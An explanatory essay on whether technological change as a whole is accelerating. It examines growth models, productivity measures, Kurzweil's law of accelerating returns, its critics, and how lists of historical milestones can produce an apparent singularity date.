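# Is Technological Change as a Whole Speeding Up?

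## What would count as technological change speeding up?

Technological change covers the invention of new tools and methods, their development into products, and their spread through society. Economists, engineers and futurists have disagreed for decades about its pace. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes the range of opinion about long-run growth. Stagnationists expect growth to slow, for instance because inventors have already made the great inventions. Accelerationists expect improvements in computing to spread through the economy and raise growth sharply. Standard economic models assume steady growth.

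The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the view that technological change is speeding up. He argues that each advance helps bring about the next one sooner, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns". Sceptics point to decades of slow productivity growth and to evidence that research yields less per researcher than it used to. The two sides disagree partly about what "speeding up" means. The phrase can mean that technology is advancing at all, that each year adds more than the year before, or that the growth rate itself is rising. Only the last is acceleration in the strict sense, and it is the hardest to establish.

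### Level, yearly gain and growth rate

An economy that produces 100 units and grows by 2% a year adds 2 units in the first year. After 35 years it produces 200 units and adds 4 a year, and after 70 years it produces 400 and adds 8. The yearly gain has quadrupled, but the growth rate is still 2% and output still takes 35 years to double. Growth would accelerate if the rate rose from 2% to 3%, which would cut the doubling time to about 23 years.

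In everyday language, acceleration has a looser meaning. A car accelerates when its speed rises, and by that standard anything that grows by a constant percentage accelerates, including a savings account at 1% interest. Some research papers also use the term loosely. *SETI's blind spot* (2026), which models the technology of civilisations as exponential growth, calls the constant in the exponent "the rate of technological acceleration", although the growth rate in that model never changes. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", one of which, "accelerating change", covers growth at both constant and rising percentages. A chart of ever larger yearly gains can therefore support a claim of acceleration in the loose sense without showing that the percentage growth rate is rising.

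### Four kinds of growth

In the table, x is any measure of the level of technology, dx/dt is its gain per unit of time, and c, k, r and M are constants. On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so the slope of the line is the growth rate.

| Growth | Equation | Growth rate | Doubling time | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dx/dt = c | falls as x rises | lengthens | rises ever less steeply |
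| Exponential | dx/dt = kx | constant, k | constant | straight line |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = kx² | rises with x | halves at each doubling | bends upward until vertical |
| S-curve (logistic) | dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M) | falls from r to zero | lengthens, until no doubling is left | nearly straight, then flattens at M |

Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx, so the growth rate, (dx/dt)/x, is k at every level of x. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting level. The level doubles every 0.69/k years, because e^(kt) reaches 2 when t is about 0.69/k. With k at 0.02, the doubling time is about 35 years, as in the example.

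Hyperbolic growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx². Dividing by x gives a growth rate of kx, so the growth rate doubles when the level does. The equation also implies that 1/x falls at the constant speed k, so it reaches zero on a definite date, t*, when x becomes infinite. The solution is x = 1/(k(t* − t)), and t* is the singularity date. Suppose x starts at 1 and k is 0.01 per year, so that growth begins at 1% a year. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. Exponential growth at 1% would have multiplied x by only 2.7 in that time.

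World population is the usual real example of shrinking doubling times. Lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute show its doubling time falling from 700 years to 130 and then to 40 between the years 1000 and 1980.

One can take such a curve seriously without believing in infinite technology. The computer scientist Ed Felten objects in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity requires doubling times that shrink to zero, and that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, but asked whether there is room to reach 10% or 100% a year. That seems the better question, because a growth rate that rose from 2% to 10% and stayed there would be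 an enormous acceleration without a singularity. Sandberg similarly argues that a singularity date in these formulas probably marks where a model stops applying because something it leaves out has begun to matter.

Growth can also be faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. Sandberg writes the general case as dx/dt = gx^φ, where g is a constant. At φ = 1 growth is exponential, and at any φ above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses an intermediate case, dx/dt = kx·log(x), in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level. This gives doubly exponential growth, which eventually exceeds any exponential but remains finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this form because he thought a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge.

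A single S-curve never accelerates in the strict sense, because its growth rate falls from the start. It can look as if it is speeding up in its first half because its yearly gains rise until x is halfway to the limit M. However, a succession of overlapping S-curves, with each technology taking over as the last one levels off, can add up to exponential growth or something faster.

These shapes are hard to tell apart when the data are short or noisy. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that direct fits of a singular curve to population and economic series gave many different solutions that matched the data almost equally well. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) fitted two curves to a list of 27 historical milestones: an exponential, which has no ceiling, and an S-curve, which had already reached its halfway mark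 in 1990. The two did about equally well except at the most recent point, which the exponential overshot.

### What to measure

So far x has stood for "technology", which no one can measure directly. Researchers instead use several indirect measures, and each leaves out a good deal.

Milestone lists are dated lists of events that someone has judged to be major steps, such as the first stone tools or the printing press. They are useful mainly because they cover periods with no statistics, but the compiler decides what counts. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) notes that such lists tend to overrate single inventions where progress came through a long series of them. Sandberg adds that recent events are better documented and feel more dramatic, and that compilers can easily pick events that fit their expectations. A list that favors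 recent events would show shrinking gaps between milestones even if the true pace had been constant.

The performance of particular technologies is a much more reliable measure, because engineers can record it in physical units or in cost per operation. Singh and colleagues review evidence going back to 1965 that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long run, each at its own roughly constant rate. Researchers had measured those rates directly for only about 30 fields, so Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 fields and estimated each field's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatments such as hair removal to 228.8% for a branch of network software. Even a constant 228.8% a year is still exponential growth, and because the method assigns one rate to each field, it cannot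 show whether that rate has changed.

Progress can also be very uneven from year to year even when its long-run rate is steady. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to track the best available performance each year. They studied 29 capabilities closely and counted any jump of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance. Of the episodes of advance, 77.8% lasted a single observed year. On average, the first jump accounted for 79.3% of the logarithmic improvement over the three years that began with it. Year-to-year comparisons would therefore show progress alternately speeding up and slowing sharply, so a claim about pace has to specify the time span as well as the measure.

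Speed of adoption concerns the technology people use rather than the best available. The two can differ widely. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's catalogue data, the median share of products that came within 25% of the frontier was 1.46%. Adoption can also come long after invention. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, gives the example of electric cars, which inventors built a century before they won even a modest market share. Adoption data don't measure how much a technology changes things for its users. A contributor to the forum thread *Is technological change accelerating?* pointed out that a mobile phone is an improvement for someone who has a landline and a far bigger change for someone who has never had a telephone.

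Papers and patents are plentiful, dated and easy to count, but they record activity, and their value varies widely. ITIF notes that one patent may cover the microchip and another something trivial, and that companies sometimes file patents mainly to defend themselves against rivals. Patent categories also change. *The evolving boundary of green technology* (2025) warns that patent classifications are not neutral, which bears on reports that green invention slowed in the 2010s. Some researchers therefore score documents instead of counting them. One such score, the disruption index, measures how often later work cites a paper or patent without also citing the earlier work it built on. These scores are meant to capture novelty, but they also depend on people's citation habits.

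### Productivity and what it leaves over

Productivity is the broadest of these measures because a single figure covers a whole economy. Its simplest form is labor productivity, or output per hour worked. *Labour Productivity as a Measure of Technological Change* (Kohli, 2025) explains the problem with using it, which is that output per hour rises when technology improves but also when workers get more of the same machines.

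Total factor productivity, or TFP, is an attempt to separate the two. The usual starting point is the formula

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor, and a is a number between 0 and 1, in practice capital's share of total costs. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output. A is TFP, the multiplier left over once capital and labor have had their due. In growth rates the formula becomes, to a close approximation:

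growth of A = growth of Y − a × growth of K − (1 − a) × growth of L

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives figures for US private business outside farming. In 2025 output grew 2.6%, capital 2.7% and labor input, adjusted for skill, 1.1%. With a at 0.375, capital contributed 0.375 × 2.7, or about 1.0 point of output growth, and labor contributed 0.625 × 1.1, or about 0.7. That leaves 0.9 points for TFP, which differs from the Bureau's published 0.8 because of rounding. Output per hour grew 2.2% in the same year, so well over half of that gain came from more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce.

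The economist Robert Solow devised this calculation in the 1950s. He found that TFP in the United States had almost doubled between 1909 and 1949, and credited it with 87.5% of the rise in output per worker, according to *Draft for comment*, an essay on growth theory for the website Roots of Progress. That result made TFP the standard economic proxy for technology.

TFP is a rough proxy for technological change. By the Bureau's description, it also picks up efficiency improvements, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses. It can also miss new technology. *Total factor productivity and the measurement of technological change* (Lipsey and Carlaw, 2004) argues that TFP registers only the returns on new technology that exceed the full cost of investing in it. If the extra cost of developing and building a better machine equals the value of the extra output, inputs and output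 rise together and TFP does not change. Their earlier article, *What Does Total Factor Productivity Measure?* (2000), recommended dropping TFP from discussions of long-term growth. That goes too far, because there are few alternatives, but they are right that low TFP growth need not mean little technological change.

Whether TFP growth has sped up also depends on the dates compared. The Bureau puts average growth at 1.3% a year in 2000–07, 0.6% in 2007–19 and 1.0% in 2019–25, so growth in the latest period was faster than in 2007–19 but slower than in 2000–07.

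Economists disagree about whether TFP grows exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?*, by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, finds strong evidence that in the United States it grows by additive steps, so the expected gain does not rise with the level. According to the working paper *Additive Growth*, living standards then rise by a larger amount each year while their growth rate falls toward zero, which means the economy is slowing down in the strict sense. The yearly gains in living standards grow even though those in TFP do not, because higher TFP also makes it worthwhile to give each worker more capital.

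### Why there is no single unit

TFP has no natural unit. Economists set it to 1.0 in some starting year and track it from there, so only its proportional changes are meaningful. Physical measures do have units, but they rarely measure what people care about. ITIF observes that extra processing power may add little value at one point and a great deal at another. If the usefulness of a computer rose with the logarithm of its speed, exponential growth in speed would increase usefulness by the same amount each year, so the growth rate of usefulness would fall.

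Combining technologies makes this worse. If two technologies both start with a score of 100, and one improves by 2% a year and the other by 20%, neither is accelerating. But the sum of their scores grows by 11% in the first year and by more than 19% a year two decades later, because the faster technology comes to dominate the total. An index that instead takes the square root of the product of the scores grows by 10.6% every year. The technologies can also be weighted by what people spend on them. Nordhaus shows that where people cannot easily substitute one kind of good for the other, spending shifts toward the slowly improving kind as the other gets cheap, and overall growth falls toward the slower rate, here 2%. The same two technologies can therefore appear to speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on the weights, and we cannot determine which weights are right by measuring either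 technology.

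## Does technology feed on itself, as the law of accelerating returns says?

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a single unit for technology: power. In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, Adams estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that pace, he thought, Americans alive in 2000 would control unlimited power. Despite the chapter's title, doubling every ten years is steady exponential growth of about 7% a year. A stronger claim appeared in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that progressed ever faster and seemed to be approaching a "singularity" in human history. Thirty years later, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, back to machines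 built long before the chip. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) combined these ideas and added a mechanism.

### The mechanism

Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, the products of one stage help to make the next. Engineers design computer chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips, so better chips speed up design. As computing gets cheaper, people also find more uses for it and spend more on it, and some of that spending pays for further improvement.

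Any single method eventually reaches a limit. Transistors can't shrink below a few atoms, for example, so Moore's law must follow an S-curve. Kurzweil argues that a new method, or "paradigm", takes over when the old one nears its limit. He counted Moore's law as the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and expected it to end by 2019. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) contrasts him on this point with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who also reasoned from Moore's law. It explains that, for Kurzweil, the overall pattern depends on the succession of technologies and not on the path of any one of them.

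The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. So better tools making better tools, by itself, produces a constant growth rate and no acceleration in the strict sense. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, total spending on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too:

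dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂N, which rises as spending rises, and the result is doubly exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay is slightly different. Taken literally, it has the growth rate rising by equal amounts each year.)

The acceleration therefore comes from spending, and the model doesn't explain why spending should keep growing exponentially. Computing's share of the economy can grow for a long time, but not forever. The model also assumes that doubling computing power always doubles the new knowledge gained per year, however much engineers already know. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as the growing research effort behind Moore's law suggests, growth could slow even while the tools improve.

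The data make it hard to tell how much the inflow of resources matters. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared a generalized Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with the total quantity ever produced. Under Wright's law the cost is aQ^(−b), where Q is cumulative production and a and b are constants. If Q itself grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the cost becomes ae^(−bgt), which is Moore's law. Production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so the two laws performed almost equally well. Their predictions would differ only if production stopped growing at its usual pace. If that growth slowed, Wright's law implies that progress would slow too. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, regard long-run improvement as independent of measures of effort such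 as the number of patents.

### A century of progress in 25 years

In 2001, Kurzweil extended the argument from computing to technology as a whole, writing that the overall rate of progress was doubling about every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress, measured at the rate in the year 2000, and that the first 100 years' worth would take 25 years.

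One can check this. If the rate starts at one year of progress per calendar year and doubles every ten years, it reaches 2^(T/10) after T years. The total progress by then is the area under that curve:

P(T) = (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1) ≈ 14.4 × (2^(T/10) − 1)

If the rate of progress doubles every decade, a century brings roughly 15,000 years of progress at the starting rate, and 25 years bring about 67. A full century of progress takes about 30 years. Kurzweil's higher figures can be reproduced almost exactly by counting each decade at the rate reached by its end. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times then add up to 100, and ten such decades add up to 20,460. He also thought the doubling time was itself shrinking, which would raise the totals. The discrepancy hardly matters for a claim this rough.

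The 25-year figure matters more because that period ended in January 2026. Kurzweil put the twentieth century at about 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate. If he was right, there has been four times as much technological change since 2001 as in the entire twentieth century, and the pace is now around six times what it was in 2000. (If the rate doubles smoothly, the multiple is 4.7 instead of four, because the twentieth century then equals 14.4 years of progress at the 2000 rate.) This is very hard to believe of technology as a whole. During the twentieth century, most households in rich countries got electricity, cars and antibiotics, and air travel, nuclear power and the computer also arrived. Smartphones, cheap gene sequencing and recent AI are large changes, but they amount to four twentieth centuries only on a measure that gives computing nearly all the weight. Someone who expects AI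 to transform everything else could reply that the forecast is only late.

Even if yearly progress doubled every decade, that alone would not show acceleration in the strict sense. In the long run, the accumulated level would also double every decade, so absolute gains would rise while the growth rate stayed at 7% a year. Only the further claim that the doubling time is shrinking concerns acceleration in this sense.

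Critics sometimes confuse exponential and hyperbolic growth too. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess discusses a later version of the forecast, in which the twentieth century's progress equals 20 years at the 2000 rate, the next equal amount takes 14 years, and the one after that takes seven. Bess continues the halving and finds that after about 27 years, a twentieth century of change would fit into eight hours, which he calls absurd. But halving the interval every time produces hyperbolic growth. If the pace only doubles each decade, the first two intervals are 12.5 and 6.6 years, close to Kurzweil's numbers, and the fifteenth still lasts about eleven months.

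### The record in computing

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. This is acceleration in the strict sense, because the growth rate itself rose, from 26% a year to 41% and then to about 100%. The points therefore bend upward on a logarithmic scale.

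Later statistical work supports him, at least for information technology before about 2005. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studied data storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six resulting series reach back to the nineteenth century. The paper used only record-breaking performances and found that constant exponential growth fit none of the series.

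It is less clear which model fits better. Hyperbolic curves did well, but their singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. Kurzweil's double exponential did nearly as well, as did a pair of exponentials joined at a single break. Even after a penalty for its extra parameters, the pair scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series. The differences were too small to pick a winner, but the models predict very different futures. Under a double exponential, progress keeps accelerating, while a single break means that it sped up once, perhaps when electronics replaced mechanical parts, and then continued at a new constant rate. Nordhaus had earlier placed such a break in computing around the Second World War.

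Kurzweil's recent figures fit steady growth better than continued acceleration. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001. He calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 262,000, and the formula he fitted in 2001 implied a doubling time of about 11 months by 2023. The 2001 essay also forecast that a dollar would buy 20 trillion calculations per second by around 2023. The scale on the book's chart of the best available machines stops at one trillion.

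The comparison is imperfect, since the two works may not count calculations in the same way. The book's own figures still give some sign of a faster pace. Kurzweil reports a 1.6-trillion-fold gain since 1959, which implies a doubling about every 20 months up to 2005 and every 16 months afterward. But he now describes the whole trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth.

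Moore's law has weakened but lasted beyond Kurzweil's 2019 deadline. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, a doubling every 27 months. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, grew much more slowly. Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and its fastest one twenty years later reached 6.2. Chip designers turned to processors that perform many calculations at once, above all graphics chips. Kurzweil's mechanism broadly predicts such a switch, although he had expected the next paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, possibly made of carbon nanotubes. The switch kept exponential growth going but did not bring back yearly doubling.

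### Beyond computing

In 2001 Kurzweil said his law applied to "all of technology". Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) collected cost data on 66 technologies, and the rates at which their costs changed varied widely.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% |
| Hard disks | −44% |
| Transistors | −39% |
| Solar panels | −10% |
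| Milk production (US) | −2% |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% |

Thirteen of the 66 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, including nuclear power, showed no statistically significant improvement. Only five got cheaper by 30% a year or more: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. No other technology got cheaper by even 12% a year. These percentages are converted from the logarithmic rates that Farmer and Lafond report. The price of coal, after inflation, has had no trend for 150 years. Solar and nuclear power both entered practical use in the 1950s, in the same countries and with access to the same improving tools. By 2013 a watt of solar capacity cost about 1/2,330 of its 1956 price, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive.

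The typical technology also did not appear to accelerate. Farmer and Lafond modeled the cost of each technology as falling by a constant average percentage, with random shocks that accumulate over time. They tested the model by making more than 6,000 forecasts, as if from past dates, for the 53 technologies that were improving. The forecasts looked up to 20 years ahead, and their errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model implied, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for some persistence in the shocks. However, many of the series cover only 15 or 20 years, which is too short to detect the slow rise in growth rates seen in a century of computing data.

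Given this background, the complaint that Kurzweil selects his examples looks fair. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about his 2005 book, whose charts cover memory chips, clock speeds, hard drives, internet hosts and similar technologies. One commenter objected that the charge is of little use without specific cases. Passenger aircraft are a clear case. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at close to 600 miles per hour, and today's airliners fly no faster. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but airlines retired it in 2003 and have not replaced it. Computers improved vastly over this period, but aircraft designers used them to save fuel and improve safety, because flying faster means more drag, more noise and higher fares.

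In 2024, Kurzweil restated the law more narrowly, saying that "information technologies like computing" get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. This version leaves out aircraft, although he still credits the law with improvements in many measures of human well-being. It is much easier to defend, but it covers technological change as a whole only if information technology takes over the rest. Some writers expect that to happen. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a claim that "almost every component of medicine" is now an information technology and so on an exponential path. Medicine uses more data than it did, but better computers don't make patients in a drug trial respond faster. And if people call a field an information technology only once it starts improving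 exponentially, no field can count as evidence against the law.

### S-curves mistaken for exponentials

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) argues that no natural growth stays exponential and that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of S-curves for permanent exponential growth. The two shapes are easy to confuse. Total US oil production since 1859 fitted an exponential about as well as an S-curve until 1951, but then fell clearly below the exponential.

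Kurzweil had anticipated this. He accepts that every paradigm follows an S-curve, but holds that the sequence of paradigms continues exponentially. He also accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but thinks the limit will not matter this century. Modis replies that a sequence of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. In his model, successive product generations get longer until the larger curve reaches its midpoint, and then get shorter. A worker loading boxes at a computer factory who sees model names change three times as often as they used to could therefore infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same observation as evidence of acceleration. Deciding between them requires knowing how much each generation adds, as well as how quickly it arrives.

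Kurzweil and Modis both expect a ceiling but disagree about how far away it is. Modis thinks it is close. An exponential and an S-curve differ by 15% once growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, so a trend that still looks exponential has at least a sevenfold increase left. To estimate the maximum, Modis argues that nothing below about a tenth of its final size can seriously affect society. He compares anything smaller to a tree seedling that rabbits can still eat. From this and a few historical cases, he concludes that the trends Kurzweil relies on have at most a 14-fold increase left.

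Later evidence has gone against Modis. Computing had plainly changed society by 2005, and on Kurzweil's figures it has become 11,200 times cheaper since. Modis expected transistor counts to level off in the late 2020s at no more than eight times their 2012 level, but by 2023 Apple's chip had about 30 times as many transistors as Poulson. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a temporary ceiling at 33% of the population, but by 2022 about two-thirds of the world's population was online. His oil example no longer supports him either. US output passed its 1970 peak in 2018 because drillers had adopted hydraulic fracturing, a new method that started a new curve, much as Kurzweil's account would suggest.

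Singh and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, which is taking a short stretch of a noisy exponential for an S-curve. They cite 1995 research on optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto chips. An apparent flattening in its performance did not last. The S-curve objection is a good reason to doubt that any trend will continue indefinitely, but it has been a poor guide to when a particular trend will stop.

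### What faster computing is worth

An example in Kurzweil's 2024 book shows that a computer's usefulness can grow far more slowly than its speed. The General Problem Solver, a program from 1959, built logical proofs by combining simple axioms. With ten axioms to choose from at each step, a proof of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible forms. A dollar now buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did then. But each extra step multiplies the work by ten, so for the same money, a program that tries every combination can now find proofs only about 12 steps longer.

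Knowledge about computers has also grown more slowly than their power. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals in computing, estimated that hardware power doubled every 18 months and the field's literature every five years. The number of papers is a crude measure of knowledge, but the gap fits poorly with a model in which knowledge and computing power rise in strict proportion.

In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence, and expected the software to come from scanning the human brain in ever finer detail. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that he dismisses practical obstacles of this sort by assuming that accelerating technology will remove them, which assumes the very point in dispute. Since then, however, cheap computing has turned out to be more useful than the proof example suggests. Neural networks, which learn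 from examples and need far more computing than the machines of 1959 could supply, now write essays and computer code, and their designers did not have to copy a scanned brain. In AI, cheaper hardware did make a better method practical, as Kurzweil's mechanism requires. Aircraft makers and drug companies have bought the same cheap computing, but aircraft makers still have to build and fly prototypes, and drug companies still have to wait for trials to finish.

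## Are the gaps between major breakthroughs shrinking?

Cost and performance data cover one technology at a time and rarely reach back more than a century. For the longer history, Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones. Several charts in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, including "Countdown to Singularity", plot the time between successive milestones. The gaps shrink from billions of years after the first stars to a few decades in the twentieth century, and on logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line. No other evidence for acceleration covers so much time. But people chose the milestones, and their choices may have created much of the pattern.

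### How the lists came about

Much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis, who later became one of his critics. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis 2002) compiles 302 dates from 13 lists of major events since the Big Bang. Its sources include the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate. Modis sorted the dates into time intervals that get wider further back, choosing the widths so that each interval contained one cluster. Each cluster became a single "canonical" milestone. The 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to 1995, the date given for both the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

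Modis wanted to measure complexity, which has no accepted unit. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then a constant divided by the gap that follows it, so a shorter gap means more added complexity by definition. The gaps are the only data used to calculate it.

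The list is weakest for the twentieth century. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Sagan's covered that century, with a single entry, so Modis added his own list. He later conceded in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the other lists had heavily influenced his own choices and the dates he had supplied for Boyer's events. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Modis also complained that Kurzweil had reached 15 "independent" sources by counting Modis's average of 13 lists as one more list.

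The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list at about the same time, without knowing of Modis's. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2018) compared the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Panov worked from 30 references, most of them Russian, and Modis had used none of them. The lists agree on both name and date for only one event, the origin of life. Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, while Panov lists seven.

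### A formula that ends in 2029

Korotayev, who studies long-run historical trends at HSE University in Moscow, turned each gap into a rate. If 50 years pass before the next milestone, the rate is 1/50 of a milestone per year. He then looked for the end date that gave the closest match between this rate and the time remaining. For Kurzweil's version of the Modis list, which leaves out the Big Bang, the result was

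rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. Korotayev had let the power of (2029 − t) vary, and it came out at 1.003, close enough to 1 to ignore. R², the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, was 0.999. Panov's list gave a constant of 1.886, a power of 1.01, an end date of 2027 and the same R².

Under the formula, milestones are about a century apart 200 years before 2029, about a millennium apart 2,000 years before it, and about a billion years apart two billion years before it. The table compares some of the gaps in the Modis list with those from the formula.

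| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Years by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stars | 10 billion | 6 billion | 4.9 billion |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 17,400 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
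| Steam engine | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Radio, car and airplane | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| Transistor and nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

This growth is hyperbolic rather than exponential, because the time to the next milestone shrinks in proportion to the time left until 2029. Under the formula, the rate of milestones rises tenfold between the years 29 and 1829. If the rate had grown exponentially, it would also have risen tenfold in every earlier 1,800-year period. Milestones 20,000 years before 2029 would then have come once every ten trillion years, which is far longer than the universe has existed. The formula puts them about 10,000 years apart at that time, which roughly matches the list.

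Kurzweil called the trend exponential, which Korotayev treats as a plain mistake. The word makes more sense in Modis's papers, because he plotted the gaps against the number of the milestone (first, second, third) instead of its date. In his exponential fit, each gap is about 47% as long as the one before, so the gaps shrink exponentially per milestone. But since the milestones also come closer together in time, the same pattern is hyperbolic in calendar time.

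### The same formula from a constant pace

Suppose that each milestone lies a fixed fraction r as far from some end date t* as the one before it. If a milestone lies D years before t*, the next lies rD years before t*, and the gap between them is (1 − r)D. The rate is one divided by the gap:

rate = 1/((1 − r)D) = (1/(1 − r))/(t* − t)

This is Korotayev's formula, with the constant equal to 1/(1 − r). It follows from nothing more than even spacing on a logarithmic timeline. Korotayev measures D from the start of each gap, as this derivation does, so a constant of 2.054 means that r is about 0.51. Each milestone lies roughly half as far from 2029 as the one before. (If he had measured from the end of each gap, the constant would have been 1.054, so there is nothing special about a value near 2.)

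Someone compiling a list of milestones can create shrinking gaps unintentionally by favoring recent inventions, which seem more relevant. Suppose one important invention appeared every ten years for 5,120 years, 512 in all, and a compiler writing in 2000 had room for ten. The compiler might keep those made 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640, 1,280, 2,560 and 5,120 years earlier. Each gap would then be exactly half the age of the milestone that begins it. The rate of milestones, calculated as one divided by the gap, would fit the formula 2/(2000 − t) with an R² of 1, where t is the year of the milestone that begins the gap, although the pace of invention never changed. The formula puts the singularity in the year of writing, so a list compiled the same way in 1500 would put it in 1500.

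The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gave essentially this derivation 12 years before Korotayev's paper. It suggests that people who want to cover both a very long history and recent events naturally spread their entries evenly over a timeline marked in powers of ten. Someone in 1600 would have listed as many great events for the previous century as people now list for the twentieth, whereas today's compiler reduces that earlier century to "the Reformation".

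The high R² is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. Time remaining varies by a factor of more than 100 million across the list, so even large errors in single gaps hardly affect the fit. R² is high even though the gap after the first stone tools is about 50% longer than the formula implies, and the gap after the first mammals is about a third shorter. Placing 27 dates at random on a logarithmic timeline of this length would typically give an R² of about 0.96. The real lists are more regular than that. Modis's may be so partly because his method finds one cluster in each widening interval, which favors even spacing. Panov's list is just as regular without that step, perhaps because compilers avoid putting two major events close together.

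The end date is also much less certain than the fit suggests. Moving it from 2029 to 2000 shortens the time between the fall of Rome and the end date by 2%, but shortens the time between the invention of the transistor and the end date by more than a third. Only the last few milestones therefore determine the date, and in the Modis list those are largely Modis's own choices. The method matters too, since Korotayev found a singularity date of 2027 in Panov's list, while Panov used a different method on the same list and found 2004.

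### Memory

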